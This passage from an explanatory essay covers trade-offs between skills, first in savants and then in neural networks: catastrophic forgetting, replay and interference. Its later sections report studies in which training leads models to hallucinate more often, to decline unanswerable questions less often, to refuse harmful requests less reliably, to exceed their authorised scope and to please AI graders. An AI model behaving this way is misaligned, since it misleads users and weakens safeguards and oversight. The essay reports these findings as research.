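These results came from very small groups, and a change in drawing style is not necessarily an improvement. None of the volunteers drew nearly as well as Nadia. Snyder called the evidence preliminary and said that independent researchers needed to replicate it. He also relied mostly on other studies for evidence that such gains weaken a person's grasp of meaning. A better test of the trade-off would measure attention to detail and understanding in the same people during the same session.

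In a later study, *Role of the left posterior middle temporal gyrus in shape recognition*, Okamoto, Seiyama and colleagues (2024) gave slow magnetic pulses to 18 healthy people while they drew geometric designs from memory. Among the 16 whose drawings were usable, accuracy fell on the most complex designs but did not change significantly on the others. The researchers stimulated an area further back than Snyder had and set a different task, so this was not a replication of Snyder's work. The pulses also may not have worked as intended, since brain activity next to the stimulated area increased.

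Snyder's account depends on one part of the brain suppressing another. Even if it is right, we could apply it to AI only after researchers found a similar arrangement inside a language model.

### Perception, obsession and practice

Savant skills may instead come from unusual perception and a lot of practice. Many autistic people are good at noticing details and patterns, and many have intense interests. Someone who notices patterns in dates and spends hours every day with calendars could become very good at calendar calculation without losing any other ability.

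Calendars follow regular patterns. March and November always begin on the same day of the week, for example, and the pattern of dates usually repeats every 28 years. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* (Bouvet, Donnadieu and colleagues, 2014) describes FC, an autistic man who used music to work out which day of the week a date fell on. He matched the seven days to the seven notes of the scale, with C for Monday, D for Tuesday and so on. He gave the right day for 18 of 20 dates and named all 60 notes in a test of absolute pitch, the ability to identify a note without hearing another for comparison. Bouvet and colleagues think savant skills develop when people with unusually good perception learn to match one structure to another, as FC did with days and notes.

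Some perceptual theories also include a trade-off, such as the theory of weak central coherence, which holds that autistic people attend to the parts of something at the expense of the whole. Laurent Mottron and his colleagues agree that autistic people pay more attention to detail, but argue that they may be just as able to see the whole.

Practice alone is unlikely to explain every savant skill. Pring points out that some talents appear very early and without training, as Nadia's did. She also thinks savants practise because they enjoy the activity, whereas other experts practise to improve.

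### Savants compared with other autistic people

Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018) tested several of these ideas in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*. They compared 44 autistic adults who said they had a savant skill, 36 autistic adults without one, and 31 adults with neither autism nor a savant skill. All three groups answered questionnaires about their senses, habits, interests and ways of thinking.

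Compared with the other autistic adults, the savants reported greater sensory sensitivity, a stronger drive to analyse systems, and more technical and spatial ability. They also scored higher on one of four measures of obsessional behaviour, the one covering worries and the need to get things "just right". The two autistic groups did not differ significantly in social or communication skills, and a further analysis suggested there was no real difference. This counts against Happé and Vital's suggestion that savants develop their talents using mental capacity not taken up by social life.

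The researchers then taught calendar calculation to 13 autistic savants, ten other autistic adults and 35 adults who were neither autistic nor savants. None of the savants said they already had this skill. The training took about 35 minutes and covered only the dates in 2015. People learned, for example, that January and October begin on the same day, and that the 1st, 8th, 15th, 22nd and 29th of a month all fall on the same day. They then answered 40 questions. Half were easier because the date fell on the same day of the week as the date in the previous question and in a matching month.

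The savants got about 74% of the answers right, compared with 58% for the other autistic adults and 77% for the non-autistic group. These differences were not statistically significant. But the savants took about 18 seconds on each of the harder questions, while both other groups took about 12.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that the savants were checking their answers more carefully, which fits with their need to get things right. The savants may also have found the task harder, although all three groups had done equally well in a test of mental arithmetic. The study found no sign that savants learn rules like these unusually fast. It can't show what savants would achieve after years of practice, and the researchers did not test the talents that participants reported.

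A much larger study found that autistic children with special skills had slightly milder social difficulties than those without. Daniel and Menashe (2020), in *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*, used parents' reports to compare 712 autistic children with at least one such skill and 2,032 with none. On a questionnaire where higher scores mean greater difficulty, the children with special skills averaged 96.0 and the others 98.8. The difference is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, but if there were a simple trade-off, the children with special skills would have had greater difficulties.

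The children with special skills also had a higher average IQ, at 96 compared with 76 for the others. Daniel and Menashe adjusted only for age and sex, not IQ, so the IQ difference could explain the skilled children's milder social difficulties or hide a trade-off between talent and social skill. The researchers add that a talent might help children socially, or that better social skills might help a talent develop.

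### Why savants always have a disability

Savants cannot show that talent impairs other abilities, because nobody counts as a savant without a disability. Suppose that 1,000 people in a town of 10,000 have a disability, and that 1% of people are outstanding musicians, both among those with a disability and among those without. The town will have 100 outstanding musicians, 10 with a disability and 90 without. Anyone who studies only those 10 will find talent and disability together in every case, although the two are unrelated in this town. The same selection effect can make a university's best mathematicians look like weak linguists.

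We would need to know whether outstanding talent is more common among people with a disability than among everyone else. Pring suggests that the often-quoted rate of one in ten among autistic children may be close to the rate among other children. Higher estimates are hard to compare with rates in the general population because many count a skill only if it exceeds the person's other abilities.

Meilleur and colleagues tested 40 autistic people and 38 others on telling musical notes apart, copying patterns with blocks, or both. Anyone who scored at least one standard deviation above their own IQ counted as having a "peak". In the autistic group, 57.5% had one, compared with 13.2% of the others, and autistic people with lower IQs were more likely to have one. But if two people are equally good at telling notes apart, the one with the lower IQ is more likely to have a peak by this definition.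 The definition does not explain the whole difference between the groups, though, because the autistic group was also better at telling notes apart when the researchers compared the scores directly.

To find out whether developing a talent impairs other abilities, researchers would have to follow the same children as the talent develops. They could test drawing, language and social understanding every few months, starting before anyone knew which children would become exceptional. If drawing competes with language, a child's language should grow more slowly than expected while their drawing improves fastest. But the same pattern might appear if the child drew more because talking was difficult. To separate these explanations, researchers could offer extra drawing lessons to randomly chosen children and check whether their language fell behind that of the rest.

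## How learning one skill can overwrite another in a neural network

Researchers can read every weight in a neural network, so they can calculate how each step of training on a new skill affects an old one.

### One training step and two tasks

A network's loss on a task measures how badly it does, so a lower loss is better. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, which shows how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. To improve the network at task A, training moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction to A's gradient, *gA*. Task B uses the same weights, so its loss changes too, by approximately

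change in loss B = −*η*(*gA* · *gB*)

where *η* is the step size and *gB* is B's gradient. To work out *gA* · *gB*, multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the results. If the total is positive, training on A also helps B. If it is negative, training on A harms B.

Suppose a network has two weights, with gradients *gA* = (1, 2) for task A and *gB* = (1, −1) for task B, and a learning rate of *η* = 0.1. One step on A lowers A's loss by 0.1 × (1² + 2²) = 0.5. But *gA* · *gB* is 1 − 2 = −1, so the same step raises B's loss by 0.1. Lowering the first weight helps both tasks, while lowering the second helps A and harms B.

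If we train on both tasks at once, the network follows the sum of the gradients, (2, 1), which lowers A's loss by 0.4 and B's by 0.1. Both now improve, even though the tasks are the same and the weights move just as far. We therefore can't predict whether learning one skill will harm another just from knowing which two skills are involved, because the order and mixture of training matter too. Alternating between single steps on A and B would have almost the same effect as training on the sum. A long run of steps on A alone could keep raising B's loss, because no steps on B would lower it again.

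The formula is accurate only for small steps. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) adds a second term for curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move. This term matters most when a network has just finished learning the old skill. The loss on that skill is then close to a minimum and its gradient is close to zero, so the formula without the second term predicts almost no damage from any new task. For a single weight at the minimum, the damage is about half the curvature times the square of the distance moved. Moving the weight by 0.2 raises the loss by about 0.02 if the curvature is 1 and by about 0.2 if the curvature is 10, so a small change to a sensitive weight can do more harm than a large change elsewhere.

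### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described "catastrophic interference", now usually called catastrophic forgetting, in networks that learned one thing after another. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, reproduced it with a small language model that learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and a variant of addition. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. When the researchers mixed in examples of the earlier tasks, it kept all four skills. The model therefore had enough capacity for all four tasks, and it forgot the earlier ones only because the training no longer included them.

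Large models usually forget much less than this under the training that developers actually use. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models with the versions they were trained from, using 12 public benchmarks. The study tracked each question separately, because an average can hide forgetting. A model that scores 70% both before and after training may have forgotten the answers to ten questions in every hundred and learned the answers to ten others. The study also corrected for guessing, because on a test with two options per question, a model that guesses both times will appear to forget a quarter of the answers.

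Most of the models showed low to moderate forgetting. Training in following instructions or in reasoning caused more losses on questions about culture and general knowledge, but improved mathematics and logic. Some of the losses were only in how models presented their answers. Models trained on code sometimes buried the answer in a program, or gave a number when the test asked for a letter. This is a nuisance for users, but the models may still have the knowledge.

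### Copying answers or reinforcing them

Developers can often teach a model a skill either by fine-tuning it on example answers or by reinforcing its own successful answers (reinforcement learning). In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested which method does more damage to old skills. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They repeated the training dozens of times with different settings so they could compare models that were equally good at the new task. Reinforcement learning left the old skills almost unchanged, while fine-tuning weakened them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

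Forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from those it would have given before. The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ *p*₀ log(*p*₀/*p*)

where *p*₀ is the probability that the original model gave to an answer, *p* is the probability that the trained model gives to it, and Σ means adding up over all the answers. Suppose a question has two correct answers, which the original model gave 80% and 20% of the time. A trained model that gives them 90% and 10% of the time has a divergence of 0.04. One that gives them 10% and 90% of the time has a divergence of 1.36, although it is right just as often. Reinforcement learning tends to find a nearby solution because it works with answers the model already gives. Fine-tuning pulls the model towards whatever answers the examples contain.

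In a small image-recognition experiment, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for various measures of how much the weights changed. For the language models, it accounted for 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues also fine-tuned the small network on correct answers chosen to be as close as possible to its existing ones, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning protects old skills by keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour, and that fine-tuning can do the same with suitable examples.

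Reinforcement learning can still cause forgetting. Ding and colleagues used it to train a model with 4 billion weights on four subjects, one after another:

| Score in | After code | After mathematics | After question answering | After creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 52.67 | 50.69 | 50.99 | 50.47 |
| Mathematics | 59.63 | 66.49 | 59.90 | 57.66 |
| Question answering | 60.89 | 60.52 | 62.34 | 62.34 |
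| Creative writing | 82.40 | 81.44 | 81.79 | 86.52 |

The model gained about seven points in mathematics and then lost them all, mostly while learning to answer general questions. Its other skills changed much less after the stages that trained them.

Harmon and colleagues found similar amounts of forgetting after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But they compared released models, which also differed in training data and duration. The experiments in *RL's Razor* better isolate the effect of the training method, though they don't show whether reinforcement learning's advantage is as large in the biggest models.

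### Does mathematics training help with anything else?

Developers often train models on mathematics because a program can easily check the answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 such models and found that most models' gains did not transfer to other subjects. A model's training method predicted transfer better than its size or design did.

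They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned from a larger model's worked solutions. Another used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. These are the average scores on four tests of each kind:

| | Original model | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
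| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

So the same problems led to a broad gain with one method and a serious loss with the other. The averages also hide differences between tests. The fine-tuned copy's score for planning rose from 10.7 to 68.6, while its score for programming fell from 29.7 to 21.9 and its score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3.

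The gains may not all come from better reasoning. The original model had only been pretrained, and such models often need carefully worded prompts to use abilities they already have. Harmon and colleagues conclude that much of the improvement after this kind of training comes from following instructions better.

In another experiment, first fine-tuning a model on 14 million examples of conversation, code, science and mathematics reduced this problem. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics then raised the model's score on graduate-level science questions from 42.7 to 58.5. Training on science raised it only to 53.8, perhaps because the questions needed more calculation than scientific knowledge. Mathematics training barely improved the model's use of software tools, which requires several rounds of action.

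### Learning several skills together

The two-weight example suggests that training on a mixture should prevent much of the damage, but experiments have given different results. In *To Mix or To Merge*, joint reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science, instructions and tool use raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 48.0 to 61.2. The jointly trained model scored 81.2 on one mathematics competition, compared with 77.7 for a copy trained only on mathematics. On one of the two coding tests, it scored 56.6, below the 58.9 of a copy trained only on code.

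*One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports larger drawbacks for a model trained on four subjects together, which was clearly worse than specialist models at mathematics, chat and following instructions, and slightly worse at code. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that adding puzzles to mathematics training raised the mathematics score from 47.5 to 49.7. But the same mixture left the model worse at code than training on mathematics or puzzles alone, and adding any other subject to puzzle training made the model worse at puzzles.

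A model trained on several subjects can score lower than a specialist without having lost any ability. If training on mathematics alone raises a model's mathematics score from 50 to 70, and training on several subjects together raises it to 65, the other subjects have slowed or limited the gain, but the model has still improved.

Ding and colleagues looked for the source of such conflicts inside their model. Across all the weights, the gradients for mathematics and question answering had almost no tendency to agree or disagree, because consistent conflict in some parts of the model offset agreement in others. If one part contributes −1 to *gA* · *gB* and another contributes +1, the total is zero, but the first part can still do damage.

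Training on different subjects also mostly changed different units, the small components that make up each layer. For any two subjects, the units that changed most overlapped by less than 19% on average. The units most active during mathematics and question answering overlapped by 52%, compared with 26% to 30% for creative writing and any other subject. Training on one subject can therefore damage another by changing units that the other relies on, even when training on the two subjects mostly changes different units.

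### More features than units

One reason skills share units is superposition. A network represents features, such as whether a word is French, as patterns of activity across its units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows that small networks can store more features than they have units by letting these patterns overlap. For example, two units can store five features as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. If one feature is fully active, each of its two neighbours also appears active at a strength of 0.31. The other two features get negative readings, which a network can set to zero.

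This works well if only a few features are active at once, because false signals are then rare. But *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) points out that a training step meant to strengthen one direction can disturb an overlapping one.

A larger network has more room to keep its features apart. If two features have random directions in a layer of *m* units, their overlap is typically about 1/√*m*, which is 0.1 with 100 units and 0.01 with 10,000. However, training does not choose directions at random, and larger networks also learn more features. Researchers have hand-built networks that calculate efficiently with overlapping features, but the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) says there is still no guarantee that training will find such arrangements.

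### Do larger models forget less?

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured forgetting in 1,500 training runs, using models with between 41 million and 1.27 billion weights. They recorded each model's loss on its original pretraining text after fine-tuning on one of 12 kinds of text, such as emails or legal documents. This formula fitted the results closely:

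loss after = loss before + *A* *D*^*β* / ((1 + *Bp*)*N*)^*α* + *E*

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of new text, and *p* is the share of old text mixed into the training. The other letters are constants that depend on the kind of new text. The model forgets more when it trains on more new text. For scientific papers, *α* is 0.74, so doubling the model's size reduces the middle term by about 40%.

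A model's spare capacity depends on how much pretraining it has had as well as on its size. Marek and colleagues pretrained small models on English and Spanish and then trained them further on Spanish. A model that had seen about 20 words or pieces of words per weight during pretraining could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English. A model of the same size that had seen 17,000 per weight had little spare capacity, so any improvement in its Spanish made its English worse. Colzato and colleagues propose this strict trade-off for brains, but the networks show it only when they have little spare capacity. The networks also learn by following gradients, so we can't tell from this result whether brains behave in the same way.

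Evidence is also mixed on whether larger models forget less. Harmon and colleagues usually found less forgetting in larger models, but they cite an earlier study in which forgetting grew with size. In *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on science questions lowered models' scores on earlier skills by 30 to 40 points at every size tested. A larger network may have room for both skills, but training that does nothing to preserve the old skill can still damage it.

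### Bringing old skills back

The simplest protection is replay, which means mixing old material into the new training. In the formula from Bethune and colleagues, *B* is 544 for scientific papers, so mixing in 1% old text has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 6.4 times larger. This reduces the middle term by about 75%.

When developers don't have a language model's original training text, the model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. During training, they penalised any change in its predictions on text it had generated beforehand, which almost eliminated the damage to its general knowledge. But when they trained the model to imitate text from another source, instead of penalising changes in its predictions, it forgot more than it did with no replay.

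Replay can protect old skills and also help a model learn the new one. Kotha and Liang found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) that replay made small models learn as much as they would have from up to 1.87 times as many new examples. In a model with 8 billion weights, it improved web navigation by 4.5% and question answering in Basque by 2%.

Brief retraining can also repair damage afterwards. The model whose mathematics score had fallen to 57.66 recovered to 66.04 after Ding and colleagues briefly retrained it on mathematics, with little effect on its other skills. Such a quick recovery suggests that the skill had not disappeared.

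In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught small networks an artificial grammar in which each symbol had several interchangeable forms, then continued training with only half of those forms. The networks soon stopped producing the missing forms, but they could still use them to predict what came next, and lost this ability only after vastly more training. A model trained on two languages and then on only one behaved similarly. A network may therefore do poorly on a test of a skill that training has not erased.

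Another approach is to merge models by combining their weights. In *To Mix or To Merge*, averaging the weights of five specialist models gave an average score of 53.7. A method that keeps only the weight changes whose direction the specialists agree on gave 61.0, about as good as joint training. But when Harmon and colleagues blended trained models with their own earlier versions, forgetting did not reliably fall, and two of the three models got worse. They suggest that the weights may have moved too far apart to combine well.

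### Can developers predict what a model will forget?

Once someone has fitted the formula from Bethune and colleagues to a kind of text, developers can use it before training to estimate the total amount of forgetting from the size of the model, the amount of new text and the share of replay. The formula does not predict which skills will suffer.

Counting words can also show which new texts are likely to cause more forgetting. When a model trains on text that never contains a word, each step slightly lowers the probability of that word. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting to the weights that produce these missing words. For a given model, they could rank texts by risk of forgetting from the frequency of each word, or piece of a word, alone. Changing one setting for those weights during training removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven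 of eight experiments where training was stable.

Predicting whether a model will forget a particular fact is much harder. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) nudged the weights of models in various directions and measured how strongly each model still favoured the correct answers. From this they could closely predict the effects of new nudges, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. But when they used the same method to make five predictions about forgetting, all five failed. In one model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the method.

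They had more success calculating an upper limit on the probability that some facts would be forgotten, and this limit held in all 112 sets of conditions they tested. The method identifies facts that the network will probably retain, but the network also retained most of the other facts. The training runs lasted only 40 or 80 steps and used a simple form of gradient descent. With Adam, a widely used alternative, the measurements became unreliable after about ten steps.

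KL divergence is a better guide to the total amount of forgetting, but researchers can measure it only once training has begun. Developers can use it to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which skill is at risk.

### Interference without any training

Two demands can also interfere while a model is answering a question, when its weights are fixed. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had already solved and turned five features of its correct answer, such as its length, style or use of certain words, into instructions. If the answer had been 80 words long, for example, one instruction might be to write 80 words. They then gave the model the same problem with these instructions added. The model could meet every demand by repeating its original answer.

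Their measure, SustainScore, is the percentage of these problems that the model still solves. A model unaffected by the instructions would score 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average of the 21 models, at 91.4%. It scored 96.7% in mathematics, 92.6% in code and 85.0% on questions that required combining several facts. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 76.3% and still solved only 50.8% of the code problems it had solved before, although it did well on an ordinary instruction-following test.

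Some of this loss comes from the change in wording, because a model may fail a problem it has solved before if the wording changes at all. To check this, the researchers rewrote mathematics problems to be as long as the versions with extra instructions, but without adding any demands. Six models still solved 93% to 98% of them, compared with 87% to 91% when they had to follow the instructions. The instructions therefore seem to have lowered scores by three to eight percentage points. The researchers did not run this check for code, where the losses were larger.

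Some failures came from faulty reasoning, while in others the model found the right solution but left out a unit or used the wrong format. Qi and colleagues found that models gave more weight to the added instructions in failed attempts than in successful ones, especially towards the end of an answer. The instructions may have drawn processing away from the problem, or models that were already going wrong may have returned to the instructions more often. Researchers could test this by reducing the influence of the instructions partway through an answer and checking whether the model solves more problems.

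## What training for reasoning or a narrow task does to honesty and safety

Training can also change a model's behaviour in ways that tests of skill don't measure. A model that has become better at mathematics may say "I don't know" less often when it can't answer a question, or help more often when someone asks for help with a crime. It hasn't necessarily lost an ability in either case, since it could still write "I don't know" or refuse. Its tendencies have changed, so these cases are closer to the question of goals than forgetting is.

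### More correct answers and more invented ones

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. In a safety report on its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) compared them with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on questions about people and on general factual questions:

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about people: correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Facts about people: hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
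| General facts: correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| General facts: hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI explains that o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more right and more wrong. If the percentages are shares of all the questions, o1 gave neither a correct nor an invented answer to 37 of every 100 questions about people, compared with 8 for o3. Of o3's 29 extra answers, 12 were correct and 17 were invented. So o3 may have stored more facts than o1 but been more likely to answer when it lacked them.

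The results for o4-mini probably have more to do with its size, since OpenAI expected a smaller model to know less and hallucinate more. The comparison between o1 and o3 can't show that reasoning training was responsible either, because o1 also had such training and the two models may differ in many other ways. OpenAI said the cause needed more research.

An experiment on smaller models gives better evidence. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They tested the models on unanswerable questions before and after this training. In one question, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one. The model is given the average of the remaining numbers and has to find the erased one, but it isn't told where the numbers start. A model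 trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

The researchers told the models to reply "I don't know" to questions they couldn't answer. One model with 7 billion weights gave that reply to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. All four models became less likely to decline on all three sets of unanswerable questions, including one about facts rather than mathematics.

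### Why a reward can encourage guessing

In the ordinary version of this training, a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, including "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of guessing correctly, a guess earns *p* on average and declining earns nothing. Even a 1% chance is worth taking. If a wrong answer costs *c* points instead, then

average reward for guessing = *p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

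which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold rises to 75%.

Developers could therefore have predicted the direction of this side effect from the scoring rule alone, although not its size.

Song and colleagues tried a different remedy, replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding the model for declining those. The model that had declined 8% of the unanswerable word problems now declined 85%. Its score fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on 40 competition problems, but it did equally well on a third set. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, two of the four models lost about ten percentage points on solvable problems.

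These losses don't necessarily mean the models became worse at mathematics. A cautious model declines some problems it would have got right by luck, and each unanswerable problem in the training replaces one it could have learned from. The remedy also worked less well on the smallest model, which hardly learned to decline until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable.

The results for factual questions are harder to interpret. After the mixed training, the 7-billion-weight model declined to answer 99% of the unanswerable ones. But that test contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined every question would have scored 100%.

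### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a large set of factual questions. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains, its hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

so it leaves out every question that the model gets right. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

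If guessing were an unavoidable side effect of ability, stronger models should guess more, and some of the results fit this. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6.2 Astra about 62 on its overall index and Gemini 4 Argon 50. The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, also seems to guess often. It answered 79% of the factual questions correctly and had a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, about 12% of its answers were wrong. That is 12 of the 21 questions in every 100 that it didn't get right, a hallucination rate of about 57%. A user would still see few false answers, because the model usually answers correctly.

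Gemini 4 Carbon fits this pattern less well. It scored 60 overall at its highest effort setting, yet its hallucination rate at medium effort was only 4%. The comparison is imperfect because the two results come from different effort settings.

Comparisons between successive models from the same company are stronger evidence that a model can become more capable without hallucinating more. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also answered 4 percentage points more questions correctly and gained 6 points on the overall index. (We can't compare its 51% with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%, because Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October.) Similarly, The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*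 reports that this earlier model's hallucination rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, and that it ranked first overall.

For a model whose knowledge stays the same, there is still a trade-off between accuracy and avoiding hallucinations. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines the other 40, so its accuracy is 60% and its hallucination rate is 0%. The second guesses all 40 and gets eight right and 32 wrong, so its accuracy is 68% but its hallucination rate is 100%. A company that cares mostly about accuracy therefore has a reason to let its models guess. The overall index gives accuracy on these questions twice as much weight as avoiding hallucinations.

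The wide spread among strong models therefore looks more like a result of different training choices than an unavoidable effect of their strength. To confirm this, researchers would need to train copies of one leading model with different penalties for wrong answers.

### Instructions about how to reason

People can read a reasoning model's working to check how it reached its conclusion. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether users can control this working. They gave six models 300 questions, each with an instruction such as to reason in French, stay under a word limit or avoid commas. The models followed the instruction in their working only 15.6% of the time. When the researchers asked for the reasoning in the answer itself, under the same instructions, the models complied 57.3% of the time.

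The researchers didn't test the same models before their reasoning training, so this does not show that learning to reason damaged the models' ability to follow instructions. The models could also often follow a rule in their answers that they ignored in their working. Kwon and colleagues suggest that developers reward correct answers and pay little attention to the working. If so, the models may never have learned to apply instructions to it.

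The researchers also tried to correct the problem in one model by fine-tuning it on 238 examples in which the working followed instructions. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. With more training, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. A drop of four points on 300 questions could easily be chance, but a drop of nine is less likely to be. Kwon and colleagues blame overfitting, meaning the model adapted too closely to training examples that differed from the test questions. If they are right, more varied examples should improve compliance with a smaller loss of accuracy.

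Comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones can also mislead. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that four reasoning models were worse than four ordinary models at working out the hidden rules of games from examples of play. Two of the ordinary models identified one unusual chess rule 55% to 65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts did so less than 25% of the time. But three of the four reasoning models were small versions, so size could explain part of the gap.

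More recent models have not followed a steady trend. OpenAI tested whether its models stay within their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, considers the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, highly intelligent but poor at understanding what users want and too good at pleasing AI graders. The first result comes from the developer and the second is one commentator's opinion, so neither is much evidence about causes, but they suggest that models can get better or worse at following instructions as their ability rises.

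### Reasoning and refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but training them to reason can weaken these refusals, even when the training material is harmless. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models*, 2026) largely restored the refusals, while accuracy on a visual mathematics test fell only from 65.2% to 65.0%.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, call the weakening "reasoning-induced misalignment" and tried to explain it. Their misalignment rate is the share of harmful requests to which a model gives a harmful response, as judged by another AI model. They first compared four models with written reasoning switched on and off:

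| Model | Maths score, off | Maths score, on | Misalignment rate, off | Misalignment rate, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.3% | 35.1% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.0% | 43.1% | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.7% | 42.9% | 7.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.7% | 42.1% | 7.4% | 14.1% |

The misalignment rate rose in every model. It nearly doubled even in the last model, which hardly improved at mathematics. This is hard to explain if refusals weaken because reasoning improves.

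Yan and colleagues then fine-tuned eight models on school mathematics problems with worked solutions. The misalignment rate rose by about five percentage points on average, though changes ranged from a slight fall to a rise of 14 points. To check whether the text of the problems alone could explain the rise, they also trained the models to copy information from the same problems without solving them. This barely changed the misalignment rate, so learning to solve the problems seems to have caused the rise.

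The kind of reasoning also mattered. Yan and colleagues found that models often took shortcuts, such as looking for support for their first idea without checking it. When the training solutions contained such shortcuts, the misalignment rate rose in all eight models. When the researchers edited the shortcuts out of solutions of similar length, the rate fell in five models, rose by one point or less in two, and rose by 29 points in the other. Training on mathematical reasoning therefore doesn't always weaken refusals, though careful reasoning doesn't guarantee safety.

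### Do reasoning and safety compete for the same units?

Yan and colleagues propose that reasoning and safety share some of the network's units, and that mathematics training takes these units over. They first looked for the units most strongly associated with refusing harmful requests. They then measured how the activity of these units changed during training and combined the changes into an entanglement score:

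entanglement = 2*SM* / (*S* + *M*)

*S* measures how much activity shrinks when the model processes harmful requests, and *M* measures how much it grows when the model does mathematics. The entanglement score is high only when both changes are large. If *S* and *M* are both 0.4, the score is 0.4. If *S* is 0.7 and *M* is 0.1, their ordinary average is still 0.4, but the score is only 0.175.

However, *S* counts only units that became less active on harmful requests, and *M* counts only units that became more active on mathematics. These don't have to be the same units, so a group can have a high score even if no unit has switched from safety to mathematics.

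The researchers compared the score with the misalignment rate at eight points during the training of each of four models. The correlation was 0.89 in one model, 0.71 in two and 0.30 in the fourth. The average was 0.65, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen units and 0.23 for KL divergence, which Shenfeld and colleagues had found to predict forgetting well. But *M* alone averaged 0.54, so adding the safety part of the measure improved the prediction only a little.

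With eight points, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant. Each model's points also come from a single training run. Any two quantities that grow steadily during training will correlate, just as a child's height correlates with their vocabulary size.

Yan and colleagues also temporarily switched off the units associated with refusals. The misalignment rate rose by 13 percentage points on average, whereas switching off the same number of random units lowered it by 2. Mathematics scores fell by 18 points, compared with 7 for random units. This is good evidence that some units contribute to both refusals and mathematics.

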